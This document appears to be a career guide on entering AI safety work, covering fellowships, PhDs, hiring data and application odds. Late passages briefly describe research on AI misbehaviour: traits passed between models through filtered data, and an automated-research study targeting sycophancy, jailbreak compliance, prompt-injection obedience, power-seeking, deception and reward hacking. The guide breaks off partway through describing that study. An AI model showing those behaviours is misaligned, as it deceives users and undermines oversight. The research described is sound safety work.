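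A better first project is to reproduce a published result. ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp in London for people entering safety work, puts its exercises online. One set covers an interpretability study of how GPT-2, a small and old language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The student runs the model on many such sentences, replaces the activity of one component with its activity on a different sentence, and records how far the probability of "Mary" falls. A large drop suggests that the component probably helps produce the right name. Once the numbers match the original study, the student can try the same method on another model or another kind of sentence.

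A student who reproduces a paper should put the code on GitHub with a short account of what went wrong, because an employer can check published code more easily than a claim on a CV. 80,000 Hours advises anyone planning to spend more than 100 hours on a reproduction to get feedback on the choice of paper first.

Applicants also need to know something about safety. MATS (2026) describes the ideal applicant to its research fellowship as someone who knows the field about as well as a person who has completed one of BlueDot Impact's introductory courses. Some engineering jobs require less, but a person who cannot explain why a project reduces risk will find it hard to choose a good one.

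### Tests of fit

Google DeepMind's safety team once published a rough test for research engineers. The team would probably want to interview applicants who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, said that anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work should get an interview straight away.

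Both tests come from an 80,000 Hours guide, which doesn't date them. They are probably about as old as a theory organisation's tests, which the guide describes as current in 2023. Neither appears in the 2026 job advertisements described below, where employers use timed coding tests, work samples and interviews. The old tests are therefore useful as a guide to the level of skill, but a student who passes one can't count on an interview.

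Three hundred hours is about eight weeks of full-time work, or 30 weeks at ten hours a week. Students can learn something important about their fit for the job from whether they enjoy most of that time, and those who hate it will have lost relatively little time. The number of hours is harder to interpret now that AI coding tools can write much of the code for a reproduction. Students still need to be able to program unaided, since some fellowships ban these tools from their coding tests.

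### Direct hire as an engineer

A strong software engineer can apply for safety jobs without a fellowship or a PhD and, according to 80,000 Hours, does not always need a background in machine learning. *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2026), an advertisement for a job in London copied on the job site ResumeGeni, gives examples of what the new engineer might build in the first six months. One example is a tool that goes through thousands of evaluation runs in parallel and picks out anything interesting. Someone who had built tools for searching server logs at an ordinary software company would know how to start.

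Employers want more experience for research jobs. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to frontier AI companies, advertises a job as *Research Scientist, Safety Post Training* with a base salary of $216,000 to $270,000. The ideal applicant has published machine learning research, used post-training methods such as RLHF, and spent at least three years working on difficult machine learning problems in research or product development, so part of a PhD can count. Scale AI says it tests applicants on building and debugging machine learning prototypes, not on the short programming puzzles that many software companies use. It encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every requirement, but a new graduate would meet very few.

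Most graduates who take this route should therefore expect to work somewhere else first. 80,000 Hours recommends a software job at a big technology company or a promising start-up, followed by machine learning engineering if the safety job needs it. It says the best places to learn machine learning engineering are probably the leading AI companies, where a trainee may well end up doing capabilities work. Formal qualifications matter less. Anthropic asks applicants for its full-time jobs to have a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience.

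Working as a software engineer first is the most affordable route for someone with debts or a family to support, because it pays a full salary throughout and the experience is useful in any software job. But a few years of building payment systems, for example, produce no research, so an engineer who wants to move into safety will probably still have to do a safety project in the evenings.

### Fellowships and training programmes

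A fellowship is a paid, mentored research programme that lasts a few months. It suits people who can already program but have not done much safety research. People can prepare for one through programmes such as ARENA, which teaches engineering skills in four or five weeks, or SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), which lets them try research part-time.

ARENA expects about 30 participants in its ninth round, which runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026. They need to program well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. After an optional week on the basics of deep learning, they build and study their own version of GPT-2, spend a week on reinforcement learning and another on evaluations, and finish with a one-week project, usually reproducing a paper. On most days they program in pairs. The dates fall during a university term, so many students will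 have to work through the online material instead.

SPAR is easier to combine with a degree. Participants work remotely with a mentor for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. Undergraduates can apply without research experience. SPAR's spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects.

The best-known paid fellowships include MATS, an independent non-profit programme; the Anthropic Fellows Program; and Astra, run by the Constellation research centre in Berkeley. Their current terms are in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, on Anthropic's page for the cohort that starts in January 2027, and in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. A fellowship's computing budget pays for rented chips and access to commercial models.

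| Programme | Time and place | Pay and computing budget | How people get a project | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time, London | No stipend; housing, food and travel | Own choice in the last week | Coding test, interview |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time, remote | Unpaid in autumn 2025 | Apply to particular mentors' projects | Written answers, interview |
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time, Berkeley or London | $1,600 a week, housing, travel and weekday meals; up to $16,000 a month for computing | Mentors and applicants rank each other | Varies: coding test, work test, interview |
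| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full-time, US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week in mid-2026 cohorts; about $15,000 a month for computing | Mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose | Technical assessments, interviews, research discussion |
| Astra (Constellation) | September 2026 to February 2027, full-time, Berkeley or London | $8,400 a month; up to $15,000 a month for computing | Host organisations pitch projects to fellows | Coding test, work tests, interview |

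Anthropic's stipend is about twice Astra's. MATS also pays less than Anthropic, but its free housing in two expensive places narrows the gap. The terms change quickly. MATS paid $15,000 for its summer 2026 programme and will pay $19,200 for the 12 weeks from January 2027. Anthropic offers economics and policy fellows starting that month $4,615 a week, a fifth more than it offered safety fellows in mid-2026.

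Applicants to MATS first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or systems security. Those who progress then apply to streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. The most famous mentor will attract the most competition, so someone who wants to study deception would do well to apply to several streams that work on it.

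Fellows spend the early weeks of the programme turning a rough idea into a project they can finish. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. Fellows traditionally write a research plan by the middle of the programme and present their results at a symposium at the end. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding, according to MATS, so a three-month commitment often becomes a year. MATS discourages applications from people who want a set curriculum or a line on their CV. They would probably get more from ARENA or an ordinary master's degree.

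One Anthropic project shows the kind of work fellows can produce. The fellows gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student became fond of owls too, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Anthropic reports that harmful traits can spread the same way, even when the data is filtered, but only if both models share the same base model. A few people with a modest computing budget could run these experiments, and the result matters to any company that trains one model on another's output.

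The Anthropic Fellows Program includes work outside safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice for new graduates, lists tracks in AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Work on performance is usually capabilities work, so it helps to read a track's description before assuming it involves safety.

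International students should also check the visa rules before applying. MATS can arrange a visa for Berkeley but not for London. Constellation supports several American visas, including those that let foreign students work during or after a degree. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

### One applicant's experience

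The blogger yeedrag applied to seven programmes, mostly in late 2025, and recorded spending about 61 hours on the applications, counting a shared coding test once. yeedrag received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, another paid fellowship. yeedrag was a strong candidate, with a first-author conference paper from a research project in the first year of university and an internship at an insurance company, testing AI systems for weaknesses. Neither the project nor the internship was at an AI safety organisation.

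yeedrag applied to SPAR first, which took nine hours. yeedrag applied to five projects and had two half-hour interviews, both about the written answers in the application. After yeedrag was rejected, both interviewers asked whether yeedrag had got in, and it turned out there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. yeedrag spoke to the organisers and got a place.

yeedrag's application to MATS took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions for individual streams. Each task in the coding test changes what the program has to do, so writing tidy code early saves time later. yeedrag got full marks. A mentor yeedrag had not applied to then sent a three-hour research proposal exercise, but no offer followed. yeedrag knew of successful applicants who had scored 480 out of 600 on the coding test, and of many with full marks who were rejected.

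Astra accepted the same coding score and references, and added a five-hour assessment in which applicants receive a research topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute also set written exercises. In an interview, a Google DeepMind researcher gave yeedrag about seven minutes for a programming problem, then asked about a research idea in the application that yeedrag had not thought about for some time. yeedrag thought the interview had gone badly, but got an offer from another mentor and accepted it.

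Other programmes tested different things. ERA had no coding test. It gave applicants 30 seconds to think about a question and five minutes to record an answer, and later interviewed them for an hour about the field and its largest risks. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London that provides £15,000 for living costs, asked about older statistical methods, and yeedrag guessed many of the answers.

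The account gives the same order of events at Astra as Constellation does for its September 2026 cohort, so it is probably still a fair guide to that programme. Applicants cannot prepare for every kind of test, but they can write one careful general application, adapt it for each programme, and reread it before an interview. They have to write it themselves, because MATS may disqualify anyone who uses a language model to write any part of an application without explicit permission.

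### A machine learning PhD

A PhD is the standard preparation for leading research, because students practise choosing a question and pursuing it for years. The degree takes four to six years. Most doctoral students in computer science receive a stipend, but it is far below an engineer's salary, so the main cost is the pay they give up.

80,000 Hours estimates that getting into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes probably requires something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. Workshops are small meetings attached to conferences, and accept shorter, less finished work. Applicants also need references, usually from professors who have supervised their research. Some people spend a year or two as research assistants to get the papers and references.

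An undergraduate can start by writing to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at their own university, who tend to reply more often than professors. The message should mention something specific, such as the student's reproduction of one of the research group's papers. A student who works on interpretability or adversarial examples in an ordinary machine learning group learns the right methods for safety work, and may find it easier to publish there than during an internship at a safety organisation.

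The supervisor matters at least as much as the university. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a supervisor's current and former students frank questions before accepting a place. A student who needs frequent feedback may be miserable in a programme that offers little, and would do better as an engineer on a team. 80,000 Hours thinks personal fit matters more than whether AI is advancing too fast for a long degree to make sense, and points out that doctoral students can do useful safety research before they graduate.

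### Theory

Theory suits students who prefer proofs to experiments. There are fewer jobs, and most junior posts are probably in universities. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theory, was open in 2023 to people with no research background. According to 80,000 Hours, it looked for creativity on open problems, experience of designing algorithms or proving theorems, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment. 80,000 Hours also suggests a stricter test, which is whether the student could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science by aiming for it throughout their degree.

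For a first project, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and a similar amount of time trying to produce new ideas about it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) offers problems that need no experience of AI safety. Levine writes for working mathematicians, though, so an undergraduate would want a supervisor.

One of his problems starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

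A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and □φ means "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem says that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Here, φ is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ existed, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. This reasoning works within PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs cooperate.

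Real programs can't search forever, so suppose each FairBot checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols. How large *k* must be for the two to cooperate is still an open question in general. Levine suggests starting with a small computation, which involves writing a limited proof search for two particular programs in a weak logical system and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. A computer science student who has taken a logic course could attempt this in a summer.

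Later positions usually require a doctorate. Chalmers University of Technology's *Postdocs in Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety* (2026) advertises a two-year job in Sweden in which researchers use methods from statistical physics to predict when training will make a model misaligned. Applicants need a doctorate in physics, mathematics, computer science or machine learning, a strong background in mathematical modelling, and enough programming skill to test their theories by experiment. Those hired spend a fifth of their time teaching.

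### Information security

Security specialists defend AI systems and study how criminals might use them. A student can begin with courses on operating systems, networks and cryptography, and practise in capture-the-flag competitions, which are legal hacking contests. The usual next step is a security job at a company that serious attackers target, such as a bank. That experience is useful at an AI company because its servers have many of the same weaknesses as a bank's.

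Shorter routes include MATS's systems security track and the security fellowship that Anthropic runs alongside its safety one. In one project, Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that looked for flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The agents found flaws worth $4.6 million in contracts that thieves had already attacked. In a separate test on newer contracts, they found two previously unknown flaws. Doing this work well requires telling real flaws from false alarms, which is more a security skill than a machine learning one.

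### Government institutes and technical policy

Governments need people who can test models and people who can explain the results to officials. The route into testing is much the same as for any engineering job in safety. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the places where former fellows work. A student can prepare by using Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation library, which ARENA's participants learn to run tests with. A small, well-documented evaluation written in Inspect would be a good work sample for either organization.

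Policy work depends more on writing and on knowing how governments make decisions. MATS wants policy professionals as well as technical researchers. It looks for policy applicants who write well, understand government and know enough about AI systems to discuss them, especially if they have worked on cybersecurity, biosecurity or US-China relations. For its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Constellation seeks people who already know a lot about catastrophic risks from AI. A computer science student already has the technical knowledge, so the most useful additions are a course in public policy, an internship with a legislator or regulator, and some published writing for readers who do not program.

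80,000 Hours sees especially good opportunities in American AI policy for people with government experience, even if unrelated to AI. A graduate could therefore take an ordinary civil service job and specialise later. Many government posts have nationality or security-clearance rules, so a foreign student should check them before planning around one employer.

### One student, two plans

A student starting the second year of a four-year computer science degree in autumn 2026, with ten hours a week to spare, would spend the first months the same way whether aiming for engineering or a PhD. The student would take linear algebra and probability as part of the degree, learn PyTorch, and start reproducing a paper in January. By the end of May, the reproduction would have taken about 200 hours.

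On the engineering plan, the student spends the summer of 2027 as a software intern, ideally with experienced engineers who will criticise their code. In the third year they do a SPAR project for ten hours a week, or about 130 hours over three months. The following summer they look for an internship in machine learning engineering. In the final year they apply for ordinary software jobs in the autumn and for fellowships in the winter. MATS took applications for its summer 2026 programme from mid-December to mid-January, and the programme started in June. A similar timetable in 2029 would suit a student who graduates in May. If the student doesn't get a fellowship, they can take the software job and try again a year later with more experience.

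This plan is easiest to change at the end of the summer of 2027. By then the student has tried both reproducing a paper and working an engineering job, and may have noticed that they cared more about why the paper's result held than about making the code run. They can still join a research group in the third year and have time to publish before applying for PhDs. If they change their mind in the final year, they may need to spend one or two years as a research assistant before applying.

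In the PhD plan, the student writes to researchers at the university in spring 2027, introducing themselves with their half-finished reproduction, and works in one of the researchers' groups over the summer. During the third year, they turn that work into a first-author workshop paper and help with a larger conference paper. They spend the next summer working with a second professor, who can provide another reference. They apply for PhDs in autumn 2028 and for a few fellowships that winter.

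The student can easily change this plan until spring 2029, when they have to accept or decline a PhD place. Papers and references also help with applications for fellowships and research jobs, so a student who declines loses little more than the time spent on the PhD forms. A student who accepts will finish between 2033 and 2035. They can still leave early, and it makes sense to set a date for that decision, perhaps the end of the first year. By then they will know whether they get on with the supervisor and will have given up only one year of an engineer's pay.

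## How many jobs are there, and how hard is it to get one?

The student starts looking for a safety job in 2029 on the engineering plan, and up to six years later on the PhD plan. Nobody knows how many jobs there will be by then, and even the present number is uncertain. In the most detailed public count, from September 2025, the author estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their working time on safety count as one FTE. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

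AI safety is a very small field, even at 1,100 full-time equivalents. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees around the time of the count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American advertisements for AI development jobs posted between January 2010 and February 2026.

### What the count leaves out

The count lists 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active. Its figures for full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) are guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research. They add up to 604 for the active organisations, or about nine each. A second list has 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs in total.

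A reader found one organisation on the technical list twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another, but the larger errors are probably undercounts. At frontier AI companies, the author tried to count only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. This gave 30 FTEs for Google DeepMind, where a reader thought the safety team had more than 40 people. The method also misses many university researchers, such as someone who calls herself a language model researcher but spends two days a week on alignment.

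Another reader noticed that the 2025 count had also raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that if this pattern continued, the current total would have to rise by 50 to 100 per cent, to between 900 and 1,200 technical FTEs. But an assumption in the 2025 model can explain much of the revision. The model treats every organisation as having always had its present number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. This inflates the earlier figures but not the current one.

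It also makes growth look slower than it was. The model gives 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs, while the author's two totals (300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025) imply about 26 per cent. For the whole field, the totals imply 40 per cent a year, though some of that comes from a longer list of organisations. The evidence supports only a rough range of 20 to 40 per cent a year.

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. A reliable estimate is among the top requests in an April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs. The nearest thing is a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which made a rough estimate from the staffing of AI companies that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, which is at least compatible with the 2025 count.

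### Who pays

Frontier AI companies pay their own safety staff, and governments fund their institutes. Most of the non-profits depend on donations. The April 2026 review estimates that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. The review's author had been in the field for only four months, but had read widely and asked more experienced people to check the draft.

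The same review estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they turn down or never examine good proposals for lack of time. A shortage of money is therefore not always what stops an organisation from hiring. The review predicts that a stock market flotation of Anthropic will bring in more donations than the field is ready to spend.

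This concentration of funding is a risk for employees. If a single foundation changes its priorities, several employers may have to cut jobs in the same year, leaving fewer openings for the people laid off. Anyone with an offer from a small non-profit has good reason to ask who funds the post and for how long. Training programmes are exposed too, since MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, lists Coefficient Giving first among the donors it depends on.

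### Evidence of demand

Employers are advertising more safety jobs. LinkedIn announced on 1 October 2026 that demand for AI safety staff had risen 91 per cent in a year, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes the figure as growth in job postings. In August 2026 LinkedIn said that all AI postings in the United States had roughly doubled since 2023, which is about 26 per cent a year. Safety postings therefore seem to be growing much faster than AI postings in general, although the two figures may not cover the same countries.

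The 91 per cent rise covers more than research jobs, because LinkedIn's category also includes jobs in policy and in building safeguards into products. The rise could mean 91 more jobs or 9,100, depending on the starting number. Postings also differ from hires, because a company may advertise the same vacancy for months without finding anyone it wants.

The salaries are very high. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus equity for a "head of preparedness", who would work on harms from cyberattacks to damage to users' mental health. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* described a research job on the dangers of AI systems that help build better versions of themselves. The table gives these and other advertised salaries.

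| Job | Company | Advertised yearly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness | OpenAI | $555,000 plus equity | Fortune |
| Researcher, safeguards against extreme risks | OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 plus equity | Segye Ilbo |
| Alignment research engineer or scientist | Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 | Segye Ilbo |
| Researcher, self-improving AI | OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000 | IBTimes UK |
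| Data scientist, safety team | OpenAI | Up to $325,000 | InternetUA |
| Analyst, enforcement of safety rules | Anthropic | Up to $285,000 | InternetUA |
| Policy strategist, child and family safety | Google | Up to $239,000 plus bonus and shares | InternetUA |
| Programme manager, integrity and compliance | Meta | Up to $209,000 plus bonus and shares | InternetUA |

InternetUA warns that its figures are the tops of the ranges, not averages. For comparison, LinkedIn puts typical advertised pay for an American AI job at $177,000. The label also covers a wide range of work, since the last three jobs in the table have little to do with the research described so far.

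Pay at this level is evidence that companies badly want certain people, but few of those people are new graduates. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* acknowledged a lack of entry-level positions on the organisation's job board. Employers in its network often said they would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience. Some of those senior jobs are never posted publicly, so the true share of jobs that call for experience may be even higher.

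### Evidence of supply

Because there are so few junior posts, beginners compete mainly for places on fellowships. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes everyone in the first stage, and the rate was about 7 per cent among those who completed all the stages. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but 27 per cent for its winter 2026 programme.

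People disagree about whether MATS fellows have become better. MATS says their technical ability has risen steadily, citing mentors' ratings, coding scores and the jobs fellows get. One critic, who hires for another organisation in the field, thinks the typical fellow has become worse, because many can no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic adds that a falling acceptance rate proves little about quality, because the rate would also fall if more people applied mainly to get a prestigious machine learning job. The two sides are partly measuring different things. MATS agrees that more and more of its mentors care mainly about skill at running experiments, and the fellows those mentors choose will naturally be better at experiments than at strategy.

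Other programmes are at least as selective. According to the April 2026 review, many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, though this figure comes from its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Even at those rates, the review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026.

Many of these programmes accept fewer people than they have room for, because they would rather leave a place empty than give a mentor someone who needs too much help. But some receive thousands of applications per round, which leaves reviewers little time for each, and even the best selection methods are only moderately good at predicting job performance. Programmes probably reject many people who would have done well.

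### Where fellows go

MATS reports that 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded organisations. Although MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, the share working in AI safety was also about 80 per cent in Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covered 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Most of those still in the field worked for non-profits. About 30 people (4.5 per cent) were at frontier AI companies in jobs outside the safety teams.

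Clay calls the 80 per cent directional, and there are several reasons to think it is too high. He found people through their LinkedIn profiles, and someone who has left AI safety for banking has less reason to list a three-month fellowship there. If he found half of all alumni this way, and only 50 per cent of the other half had stayed in the field, the true figure would be 65 per cent. The dataset also includes current participants, who have hardly had time to leave. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition, which he described as "eyeballing it a bit" after readers expressed surprise at the result.

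Some people stay in the field by doing another fellowship rather than getting a permanent job. In Clay's data, 11.1 per cent of people did another fellowship after the one he was studying. The share was 6.9 per cent for MATS and 20.2 per cent for ERA, one of the programmes that made yeedrag an offer. A second fellowship is sensible for some people, as three months is a short time in which to change career, but others may do one because nobody has hired them.

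Neither figure measures the fellowships' effect, because people who win a place are already skilled and committed, and many would have found safety work anyway. Researchers could estimate a programme's effect by comparing the lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the highest-ranked it rejected, who should be nearly as good. Clay lists this as an open question and was looking for collaborators.

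### Why fellows and jobs do not divide

The number of vacancies each year depends on how fast a profession grows and how often people leave, so one with 1,100 members might have 50 a year or 500. The 1,100 FTEs are the people at work at one time, while the 2,000 or more fellows are those who finish in a year, so dividing one number by the other doesn't show that there are two newcomers for every job.

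It would be better to compare the number of fellows with the number of vacancies. If technical work grows by 21 per cent a year and non-technical work by about 30 per cent, as the 2025 count suggests, the field adds roughly 126 technical and 150 non-technical FTEs a year, or 276 in total. Replacing people who leave creates more vacancies. This comparison looks even worse for fellows, but it is not a reliable estimate either. The count leaves out many jobs in universities and companies, and a person who does two fellowships in a year is counted twice among the 2,000 to 2,500. Some fellows also return to their doctoral studies or to jobs they already have.

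The figures are still hard to reconcile. If 80 per cent of 2,000 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, more than the whole 2025 count. The field may be much larger than the count suggests, much of the "work in AI safety" may consist of short grants and further fellowships, or the class of 2026 may not do as well as earlier ones. All three are probably true to some extent. The 80 per cent figure describes people who finished when there were fewer fellows to compete with, so it may not hold for a student finishing a fellowship in 2029.

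### The shortage of supervisors

Organisations with money and thousands of applicants still find it hard to grow. The best evidence on why comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They told him that the main constraint on technical work is a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of the guidance falls.

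A non-profit with nine staff, about the average in the 2025 count, might have two people senior enough to supervise, each already looking after three others. If a donor offered to fund four more junior researchers, hiring them would leave each supervisor with five people to guide and little time for research. The organisation may sensibly decide to hire one person who can work alone instead of the four juniors, even if that takes a year.

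This is why employers select so hard for independence. According to MATS Research, they want people who can set their own direction and contribute from the start, because they have no room to train someone or to make a mistake. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. One employer complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave less weight to interviews, degrees and even publications.

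A fellowship helps because it gives a mentor three months to form an opinion of the student. This finding suits an organisation that runs one, but it fits evidence from hiring elsewhere. Chouhan (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says job market is ‘frozen’*, cites LinkedIn research in which American applicants who already had a connection at a company were nearly seven times as likely to get the job. Some of that gap must exist because people with connections also tend to be better qualified. Still, a student probably gains more from doing careful work for one respected researcher than from sending out another 50 applications.

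Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Both groups would like fellows to leave with a standard written evaluation from their mentor. Until that becomes normal, fellows can ask for one that covers their judgement and independence as well as their results.

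At some large organisations, managers had the capacity to take on more people but could not get approval for extra posts. The April 2026 review finds shortages of research managers, who need not be outstanding researchers themselves, and of experienced operations staff, who run an organisation's hiring, finances and contracts. It also reports that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, while very few programmes train people in them. This may be the most useful finding for a computer science student who likes security, though the review adds that AI systems' growing skill at hacking makes future demand hard to predict.

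### Research jobs and implementation jobs

The MATS interviews also show that frontier AI companies have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers look for new methods and test whether they work. Implementation engineers build those methods into the models that customers use, and must avoid making the models worse in other ways. For example, a researcher might show that a new kind of training makes a model refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. An implementation engineer would have to achieve the same thing without making the model less accurate, worse at programming, or unwilling to help a network administrator test her own firewall.

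Companies fill implementation posts largely from their own engineers, who already know the systems, and MATS Research says nobody can study this work outside such a company. Fellows have a better chance at research posts, especially if they have a particular skill such as designing evaluations for language models. A student who prefers implementation should therefore spend the early years on large, shared software projects. The interviewees also said many fellowship candidates are weak in this area.

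In late 2025, technical employers mostly wanted people who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, whom MATS calls "iterators". Fellowships also mainly produce iterators. But the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. Most of the technical organisations thought that "connectors", who start new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years. They also expected to give more weight to research taste, the ability to choose questions and experiments that are worth the time. OpenAI already asks for people who are "tasteful and strategic" in its advertisement for a researcher on self-improving AI.

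These are the impressions of 23 people. MATS chose them from its own knowledge of the field, and one person interviewed them. MATS says that the study was not quantitative and that it spoke to fewer people in governance. The finding about supervisors is the most trustworthy because it concerns a problem the interviewees face every week. Their forecasts deserve less weight. When a reader asked how well the previous edition's predictions, from 2024, had turned out, MATS had not checked them formally and offered only its impression that they had pointed in the right direction.

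### One applicant's odds

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* is a guide for people put off by figures like these. Pivotal runs a research fellowship and estimates that it accepts about 3.5 per cent of applicants. If results are independent, a student who applies to six programmes with that acceptance rate has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.965⁶). It would take 20 such applications to reach an even chance.

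Real applications are not independent, because the student sends all six programmes roughly the same CV, references and research ideas, and may even reuse a coding score, as yeedrag did. Whatever displeases one reviewer may well displease the next. In the extreme case, where all six programmes used the same test and the same pass mark, applying to all six would give the same 3.5 per cent chance as applying to one.

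Chances also vary widely between applicants. A reader of Pivotal's guide argued that a few applicants probably have a very good chance while most have almost none. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 applicants were strong and had a 26 per cent chance at each programme, and the other 900 had a 1 per cent chance, the average would still be 3.5 per cent. After six applications, a strong applicant would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.74⁶), while each of the others would have a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶). The average across all 1,000 would be just under 14 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if everyone had the same chance, because strong applicants would often get several offers each. They can accept only one at a time, so some of those places would pass to other people.

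yeedrag received three offers from seven applications. If each application had carried a 3.5 per cent chance, independently of the rest, three or more offers would happen to about one applicant in 740. yeedrag's programmes did not all have that acceptance rate, but a much likelier explanation is that a person with a first-author paper and relevant work experience never had average odds.

Application results give students some evidence of which group they belong to. In the invented population, an applicant starts with a 10 per cent chance of being strong. One rejection lowers this only to 7.7 per cent, because any single programme rejects most strong applicants too. Six rejections lower it to about 2 per cent. Real applicants differ by degrees and improve from year to year, so six rejections are a good reason to do another project before applying again, but not to give up for good. Reaching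 a final interview is encouraging even without an offer.

Pivotal suggests comparing the cost of an application with its expected benefit. In one of its examples, an undergraduate has a 2 per cent chance of success and needs four hours to apply. The student values an hour at £20, so the application costs £80. The stipend and expenses are worth £7,500, and the student values the mentoring, the contacts and the good the work might do at another £8,000, but would give up £3,000 from a part-time job. Success would therefore bring a net £12,500, and a 2 per cent chance of that is worth £250. Pivotal adds £10 for what the student learns by applying. The application is worth 250 + 10 − 80 = £180, and it stays worthwhile until the chance of success falls to about 0.6 per cent.

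Pivotal wants people to apply, and the £8,000 is a figure the student chooses. Without the £8,000, the same application is worth £20. The reader who raised the point about unequal odds also objected that many applicants already make as many applications as they have energy for, so time spent on Pivotal is taken from applications with a better chance. Rejections are also discouraging, and most come without feedback. Longer applications need better odds to be worthwhile. One that took 22 hours, as yeedrag's to MATS did, would cost £440 at the same rate, and the student would need a 3.4 per cent chance of winning a fellowship of the same value to break even.

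## Will there still be work for beginners as AI takes over research tasks?

A student who finishes a fellowship in 2029 may find that a kind of job common in 2025 has become scarce. The employers MATS interviewed expected AI systems to do more of the experimental work that juniors do. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI systems did much of this work.

### Agents that fix known problems

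In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents the work of a junior alignment researcher. Each team had to post-train a small open-weight model to stop one of ten kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying injected prompts, seeking power, deception, hallucination (making claims that a source does not support), social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

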